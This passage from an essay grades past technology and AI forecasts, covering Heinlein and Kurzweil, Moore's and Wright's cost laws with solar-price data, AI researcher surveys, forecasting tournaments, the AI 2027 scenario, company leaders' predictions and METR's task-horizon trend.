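The engineer had a point, because volunteers skipped many of the predictions, and counting every verdict equally gives more weight to the predictions that more people graded. But averaging the verdicts on each prediction, as he did, tends to pull results towards the middle of the scale. If four volunteers say "true" and one says "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". That is why his method reduced the share of false predictions as well as the share of true ones. Neither method gives a result anywhere near 86%.

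His objection about boldness is stronger. The successes on Kurzweil's Wikipedia list were mostly tame, such as the continued spread of hearing implants, while daring predictions, such as an average life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019, were not coming true. This record doesn't support his admirers' argument that even a low success rate is valuable if the predictions are daring enough. Nor are the tame successes evidence for the assumption behind the daring predictions, that progress in almost every field would keep accelerating.

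For the same reason, the last column of Arb's table is more informative than the overall rates. Even if a few of its grades are wrong, Asimov and Clarke got about half of their difficult predictions right. Karnofsky's verdict seems fair for them, but it does not fit Heinlein or Kurzweil.

The engineer also thought he knew why some people predicted better than others. He had graded futurists from a Wikipedia list, and the highest score was only 10%, leaving out those whose predictions were too vague to score. These futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially. People with detailed knowledge of their own field did much better, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser could become more important than the operating system. But the comparison was unfair, because he had picked the successful group from memory, already knowing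 that they had been right.

### One prediction, four grades

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Taken literally, this was an excellent forecast, since the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, in 1961.

Arb nevertheless marked it as wrong. Its data collector explained to readers of Karnofsky's essay that Heinlein's sentence follows a scene in which a couple talk about an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon, so Heinlein seems to have meant travel for ordinary people. The reader who had objected to the grade checked the passage and agreed that it pointed towards mass travel, though he thought Heinlein could still have insisted on the literal meaning.

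| Rule | Event that counts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Gagarin's flight, 1961 | Correct |
| Arb's reading in context | Space travel for ordinary people, which had not arrived by 1999 | Wrong |
| Kott and Perconti's rule | Any working system, even an experimental one, by the deadline | Correct |
| The 30% rule, with fifty years as the horizon | Human spaceflight between 1984 and 2014 | Wrong, because Gagarin flew too early |

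The 30% rule suits this sentence badly because Heinlein gave fifty years as a limit, not as his estimate. The first paying space tourist was Dennis Tito, an American millionaire who flew to the International Space Station in 2001. If we count his flight as the start of travel for ordinary people, it falls well inside the rule's window and the forecast passes, even though Heinlein had promised space travel "much sooner" than fifty years and Tito flew after 52.

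## Microchips and solar panels: forecasts made by extending a measured trend

Albright thought the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications did well because those technologies were already getting steadily cheaper. Some forecasters rely only on such a trend, measuring how fast a cost has been falling and assuming it will keep falling at that rate. Anyone can repeat this calculation on old data, so researchers have tested the method thousands of times, which nobody could do with the personal judgement of forecasters like Kahn and Clarke.

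### Two rules for falling costs

The general form of *Moore's law*, named after the American chip engineer Gordon Moore, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.10, the cost falls by nearly 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

Under *Wright's law*, cost depends on cumulative production, x, which is the total number of units that anyone has made so far:

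C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in production, reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting value.

Theodore Wright proposed this rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later forecasters applied the rule to products whose designs changed completely.

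Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait, but under Wright's law somebody has to keep making them. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% every year and both laws fit. Their predictions would differ only if the growth rate of production changed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law was right.

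### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an American maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a chip lowered the cost per component up to a point, beyond which so many chips came out faulty that the cost rose. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the lowest-cost number at the time at 50 components per chip and estimated that it had doubled about every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

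According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. That is very little data for a forecast ten years ahead, and he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". But he also checked whether a chip with the predicted 65,000 components was physically possible. At the spacing engineers already used, the components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and a flat chip had enough surface to lose its heat.

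The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten, so the 1975 chip had about half as many components as Moore had forecast. At that pace of nearly one doubling a year, the tenth would have come only about a year late, for a delay ratio of 1.1.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded another chip company, Intel. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 among three causes.

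| Cause | Contribution, 1959–1975 | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | About 20-fold | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines, closer together | About 32-fold | No change in the trend |
| Cleverer designs that wasted less space | About 100-fold | At most another fourfold |

The third cause had contributed most, but it was nearly exhausted because the newest memory chips had little wasted space left. The other two alone would have doubled the number of components on a chip about every 21 months. Moore forecast that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and that chips would have several million components within ten years. He was roughly right, since memory chips with about two million components went on sale around 1985.

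This second forecast is more impressive than the first because Moore worked out what had produced the trend and predicted when it would slow, rather than extending it again after it had held for ten years.

Chip companies then adopted the trend as a target. Intel's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a page on the company's history, calls Moore's law "the principle that would guide microchip development", and the abstract of a 2006 reprint of Moore's article calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published shared roadmaps of which improvements it would need and when. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and the shared dates reduced the risk that one company would waste money by being ready years before the others.

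So the trend lasted partly because the industry coordinated, and an unplanned trend might not have lasted as long. But the roadmaps can't be the whole explanation, because fusion researchers also had a dated plan in 1976. Chipmakers could pay for each step by selling the chips from the last one, while fusion researchers had nothing to sell.

### Testing the rules on old data

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws by *hindcasting*, which meant fitting each law to the data available by some past year, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They had annual costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared five formulas using 37,745 forecast errors, after discarding a sixth that fitted the past well but forecast badly. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind.

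They summarise the errors as growing at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year", which is easy to misread, because it isn't the percentage by which the cost forecast was wrong. It refers to the square root of the logarithm of the error. Using the middle of their estimates,

√|log₁₀(actual cost ÷ forecast cost)| ≈ 0.175 + 0.025 × years ahead

For a forecast ten years ahead, the right-hand side is 0.425. Its square is 0.18, and 10^0.18 is about 1.5, so the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. A technology that gets 10% cheaper each year would then reach the forecast cost about four years early or late. The delay ratio would be 0.6 or 1.4, so a typical ten-year forecast would narrowly fail the 30% rule. The method's main advantage is that its users know in advance roughly how large their error is likely to be.

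Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with variance K². The shocks last, so a technology that has one bad year stays more expensive than it would otherwise have been. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead, which can go wrong in two ways:

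- The future shocks add up. After τ years, their combined variance is τK².
- The estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies this by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

The expected squared error is therefore proportional to τ + τ²/m. (The full formula has a further correction because the forecaster must also estimate K.) When someone uses ten years of data to forecast ten years ahead, future surprises and uncertainty about the true trend contribute equally to this error. For longer forecasts from the same data, uncertainty about the trend contributes more.

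| Years ahead | Typical error in cost, from Nagy and colleagues | τ + τ²/m with 5 years of data | τ + τ²/m with 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.2 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.5 | 30 | 16 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.9 | 100 | 45 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, probably because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose the value that best matched the errors, so only the growth of the errors, not their size, tests the model. Costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

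*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar test in which Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. Forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is not a reason for more confidence.

The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than they should. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity and petrol. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the "vast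 majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The hindcasts therefore show how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology that turned out to be in the minority that improved.

The sample is also narrow, since Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as part of the chemical industry. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive. The two sets of hindcasts are hardly independent, because they share most of their data and J. Doyne Farmer worked on both.

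### Solar power

In 1956 solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond calculate that panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while coal cost about the same as in 1890.

Most of the models that governments use to plan climate policy did not assume that this trend would continue. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020.

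| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| All projections | Less than 6% | More than 54% |
| Panels' earlier trend | 10% | 35% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

The average projection for 2020 was nearly four times too high. Extending the old trend would also have been too pessimistic, but by a factor of less than two. (The trend is for panels alone and the other rows are for complete systems, so this comparison is rough.)

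Many of the modellers did use Wright's law, but they also set limits on it. Without limits, building solar panels in a model lowered their cost, which led to more building, and installation could become implausibly fast. The modellers therefore capped the rate of construction and often set a minimum cost, or floor. Both kinds of limit could only make solar power look more expensive, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for having floors. The modellers called their results projections to signal that they weren't forecasts, but a government comparing the costs of different policies still needed realistic numbers.

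Experts can also be too optimistic about costs, as they were about American nuclear plants. Past costs would have been a better guide than the experts for both nuclear power, which had been getting more expensive, and solar power, which had been getting cheaper.

Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with a wide range around each figure. They put the cost for large solar plants at about two-thirds as much, which implies about 2.3 cents for 2025. The world average for new large plants that year was 4.4 cents, or about 3 cents after adjusting for inflation since 2010. The adjusted cost was somewhat higher than they forecast, but well within their range.

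The 2025 figure comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental organisation, and is no lower than the figures for the previous two years. PV Tech's *IRENA* (2024) puts the agency's 2023 figure at 4.4 cents as well. According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the cost of solar electricity rose by 0.6% in 2024, even though installing a plant became over 10% cheaper. The cost did not change in 2025, although IRENA's *renewable power generation costs 2025* records more than 500 gigawatts of new solar capacity. The world already had about 1,900 gigawatts, so under Wright's law, with a 20% cut per doubling, the cost should have fallen by about 7%.

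It is too early to say that the trend has ended. Farmer and Lafond estimated that the yearly shocks to the cost of solar panels have a standard deviation of about 15%, so two flat years instead of two 10% falls are well within normal variation. The cost of electricity also depends on loan interest and how sunny the sites are, and neither improves as factories make more panels. But in IRENA's full report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect costs to fall more slowly up to 2035 than they did before. The installed cost of batteries for storing the electricity is still falling quickly, and dropped by nearly 30% in 2025 alone.

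### When a trend stops, and what it is for

A cost curve does not show where it will end, and neither did the trend in processor speed. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached about 2,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest ran at only about 6. Moore had written in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This held for about forty years, until engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough as they made transistors smaller. They continued to fit more transistors onto each chip after the rise in speed had stalled.

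The cost trend for coal power broke in a similar way. Farmer and Lafond cite *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) for the finding that coal plants became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. A forecaster in 1980 could not have predicted this from the curve. But anyone who split the cost of coal power into its parts, as Moore did for chips, would have noticed that fuel was a large part of it and that its price had never fallen for long. That limited how cheap coal power could become, however cheap the plants were to build.

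Looking for limits in this way can also mislead, as it did when modellers set floors on solar costs. Moore had measured how much each cause contributed to the trend and could identify the one that was running out, but the modellers seem to have chosen their floors without such evidence.

A trend in one measure is also weak evidence about others. The Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that the speed of disk drives improved far more slowly than chips did, because a drive has to move a mechanical arm across a spinning disk. Someone who predicted a whole computer's speed from its transistor count would have been much too optimistic.

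Predicting what people will do with a cheaper technology is harder still. In 1965 Moore foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment, all of which were later built. But he could not have inferred them from his graph, which would have looked the same if nobody had wanted a computer at home. Similarly, someone extending Moore's trend could have predicted quite well when computers would have the storage Turing wanted for the imitation game, but not that the program would take more than twenty years longer.

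## Forecasts of AI capability, 2016–2026: which came early and which late

The AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s nearly always expected too much too soon. Since about 2021, the usual mistake has been to expect progress too late, at least on *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Surveyed researchers, professional forecasters and some well-known sceptics expected difficult mathematics to take machines years or decades longer than it did. Company leaders who predicted when AI would write nearly all code or join the workforce mostly named dates that were too early. Both errors are possible at once because scoring well on a test is a much narrower achievement than doing a job.

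### Four surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of four surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. The respondents publish at leading AI conferences, and the main question is when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

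| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 forecasts from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article gives the 2022 forecast as 2059, whereas *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* implies 2060.

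It is too early to judge whether these dates are right, but the researchers' revisions suggest that they had not allowed for a steady trend. Forecasters who have allowed for one should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. Between 2022 and 2024 the researchers moved theirs about 17 years earlier.

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. The group's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved in the wrong direction, from 2062 to 2076. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that persuaded many people that larger models would keep getting better.

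AI Impacts collected the answers to the newest survey in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these researchers expect faster progress, as their employers' leaders do, a fuller sample would have given a date before 2042.

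### Why the 2016 panel looked accurate

Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports an expert panel's view that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The 2016 survey at first looks like an exception. Its respondents also predicted when 32 milestones would be reached, and Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked which had been reached by mid-2023.

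By Alexander's count, the panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside its 90% range. The panel predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and Alexander graded both forecasts as exactly right.

In summer 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions, in the same words, to a mostly new panel. This time nine milestones came earlier than the panel's median date, eight of them outside its 90% range. Three of the nine had happened before the survey. For instance, the panel expected an AI to beat poker champions in 2027, but the AI Pluribus had done so in 2019. Five more, which the panel had placed four to ten years away, came with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed.

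The two panels had much the same expertise, and the second had six more years of evidence. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2023 and researchers always say it is about six years away. Their 2016 forecast of 2022 would be off by one year, while their 2022 forecast of 2028 would be off by five, although they knew no less than before. Armstrong and Sotala had found a similar habit in older forecasts, which most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

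The researchers' median date moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six years if they had relied on this habit alone, and only in response to news if they had relied on a settled view of each problem. Alexander therefore places them about halfway between the two.

His tables contain stronger evidence of guesswork than that average does. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. The problems range from folding laundry to the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, so AI is unlikely to solve half of them in the same year.

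But a score of nine early and none late exaggerates how much worse the 2022 panel did. The earliest date it gave for any milestone was 2024, so none of its forecasts could have been late by mid-2023. The grading is also uncertain, since Alexander counts speech transcription as achieved in his first table but not in his second. The panel can fairly be faulted for the three milestones that had already been reached and the five that were reached within months. Those errors are bad enough to suggest that the 2016 panel owed much of its success to luck.

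### How wording and averaging change the date

AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do so for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2016 the forecast date for occupations was 77 years later, and in 2024 it was still 56 years later.

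The gap may exist partly because the question about occupations followed a list of particular jobs, which perhaps made respondents think about the difficult ones. Alexander thinks most respondents had no worked-out view and came up with one on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are not sure why the gap is so large.

The format of a question also affects the forecast. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. For one image-recognition milestone, the first group's answer was 2020, so the second group's figure for 2026 should have been well above 50%, but it was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models,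 found that such changes can shift a date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Researchers turn hundreds of survey answers into one date by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people put the chance of some achievement by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%, so the panel looks twice as confident when researchers use the mean.

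The 2016 panel's score depends on how its forecasts are combined. Alexander used each milestone's median date, and by that method the panel expected 28 of the 32 milestones by 2026. The survey paper instead averaged the probabilities and counted 20 milestones within ten years. Someone grading the survey in 2026 could therefore find the same forecasts far too optimistic by the first method and much less so by the second.

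### Forecasting tournaments

AI researchers may know little about forecasting, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on those questions overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

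One question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts put the chance at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

A single event can't show that 2.3% was a bad estimate, but the forecasters made the same kind of error on three benchmarks. The experts had given probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% to the results AI models later achieved, and the superforecasters had given about 9%, 7% and 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes another contest, from 2021, in which superforecasters also underestimated benchmark scores.

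The participants expected too much from cheap green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust cautiously. This works well for elections but badly when the rate of change has just increased.

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members regularly answer new questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of its early forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

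| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

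Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The 94% score is therefore hard to compare with forecasts about the original set, but scores had passed the 32% that Todd forecast before the correction, a year earlier than he predicted.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points, but he now believes that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb steeply within a year or two.

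Todd was grading his own forecasts and had argued in public that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in showing that progress was fast. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own panel, writing that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Not every forecast on the panel was too cautious. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may prove too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees they were right.

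### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors are in mathematics. The table's milestone dates for 2016 and 2022 come from Alexander, the one for 2023 from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and the one for 2024 from Todd.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% date | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Match the best Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2025, according to DeepSeek | 0.3 |
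| 2022 | Match the best Putnam competitors | 2027 | 2025, according to DeepSeek | 0.6 |
| 2016 | Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2026, if OpenAI's proofs hold | 0.2 |
| 2023 | Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | September 2026, if the proof holds | 0.1 |
| 2024 | Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026, if the proof holds | Under 0.1 |

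DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The last three rows depend on claims by OpenAI. In September 2026 it claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. By early October it had claimed hundreds of other results. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, so these ratios are provisional.

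Every forecast in the table fails the 30% rule because the capability arrived too early. In the last two rows, researchers predicted that something was almost thirty years away when it may have happened within three. The earlier record of thinking machines, translation and fusion contains no similar case.

Better-informed people also thought AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize problem soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected AI to be much better at solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, than at finding new ideas.

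AI probably improved at mathematics so quickly partly because computers can often check answers automatically, which lets companies train models on vast numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. Most work can't be checked this way, so if this explanation is right, AI's early success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how soon it will manage a hospital or run a company.

### A date that moved later

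Metaculus is a website that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people. In its best-known AI question, they predict when a "weakly general" AI will exist. By July 2026 the typical answer was August 2028, later than it had been in 2025, even though models had beaten most forecasts on specific tests in the meantime.

The question's wording may explain this. Alexander describes the main requirements as passing the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpreting ambiguous sentences and playing video games. The machine must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices. A single system must meet every requirement, so the date depends on which one takes longest and on whether anyone runs the tests. An AI company gains little from running a formal Turing test or teaching its best model an old video game. If nobody runs the tests, the forecast date will slip by about a year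 every year, however capable the models become.

The slip is also small compared with earlier swings. In Alexander's account, the date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model built on known principles. He notes that if the mid-2023 estimate was right, the estimate three years earlier was off by 25 years. A median that moves this much is a reasonable summary of current opinion but a poor basis for plans that depend on a particular year.

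### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 five researchers at the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people within about two and a half years. It gives numbers and dates for many intermediate steps, so anyone can check it before 2027.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the forecasters graded their own forecast in February 2026 and put progress at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had expected. Their figure for 2025 was about 65%, and by July 2026 it had risen to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70–90%.

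If AI keeps moving at 65% of the forecast speed, each step will take 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as forecast. At 75%, this delay ratio is about 1.3, almost exactly the limit of the 30% rule. Few of the technology forecasts covered so far did as well, although the AI forecast has been tested over only fifteen months and the most dramatic predicted steps are still to come.

An average pace also hides errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. Other measures must have been well behind the scenario to bring the average down to 75%.

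Authors who grade their own forecast choose which measures count and how to weigh them. Here they graded themselves unfavourably, which makes the result more believable than a favourable one would have been. Todd also points out that they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but the year by which they gave it an even chance was later.

The authors have moved their own dates back and forth. After the grading in February 2026, they expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. In November 2026 they published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

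### What the companies promised

AI companies know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, but they also profit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with an unnamed grader, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. It judged only one correct, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so 20% is not a fair estimate of the industry's success rate.

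| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any human (Elon Musk, xAI) | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI agents join the workforce (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
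| An automated AI "research intern" (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| AI does most software engineering from start to finish (Amodei) | January 2026 | Between July 2026 and January 2027 | Open | |
| 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor unaided (Jack Clark, Anthropic) | May 2026 | End of 2028 | Open | |

Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so the site's verdict seems harsh. Mullins's rules would have excluded Altman's forecast because of the word "may".

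Amodei made a more definite forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, though he did not say whose code he meant. This was far from true of the world's code in September 2025. His own company, Anthropic, reached that level sooner, but its figures are inconsistent. Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In June Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

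Merged code is the stricter measure because engineers have accepted it into the company's software. If we accept Cherny's figure, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic after about ten months instead of six, a delay ratio of 1.7. If the share was still below 90% in May, the ratio is at least 2.3. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude to programmers.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would not measure how much work AI has taken over, because people still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it when it fails. Anthropic's researchers estimated that one of the company's models had made them about four times as productive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this estimate as likely overstated.

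OpenAI's goal of building a research intern has the best result in the table, a delay ratio of about 1. The company set the goal in October 2025 and announced in September 2026 that it had met it. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

But OpenAI set the goal, defined success, ran the measurements and declared the result. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, which many readers would not expect of an "automated intern". The claim may well be true by OpenAI's definition, but it should count for less than the olympiad result, because those problems came from outside OpenAI and official markers graded the solutions.

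Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that something they expect in six months takes six to eighteen months. That is a delay ratio between 1 and 3, and most of this range fails the 30% rule. A one-year error seems slight when the question is whether AGI will come this decade or next, but it would ruin a company's staffing plan.

### METR's task horizon

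METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, has the closest equivalent in AI to Moore's trend line. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, which take from seconds to many hours. They run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the time the tasks take people. The *task horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A stricter version uses 80% and gives a much shorter horizon.

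In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and projected that within about five years AI could do many software tasks that take a person a month. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. Since 2024 the doubling time had been nearer four months, so forecasters had to choose between two trends. The table extends both trends from a one-hour horizon in March 2025.

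| Horizon | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | June 2027 | June 2026 | By March 2026 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | Mid-2029 | August 2027 | Open |

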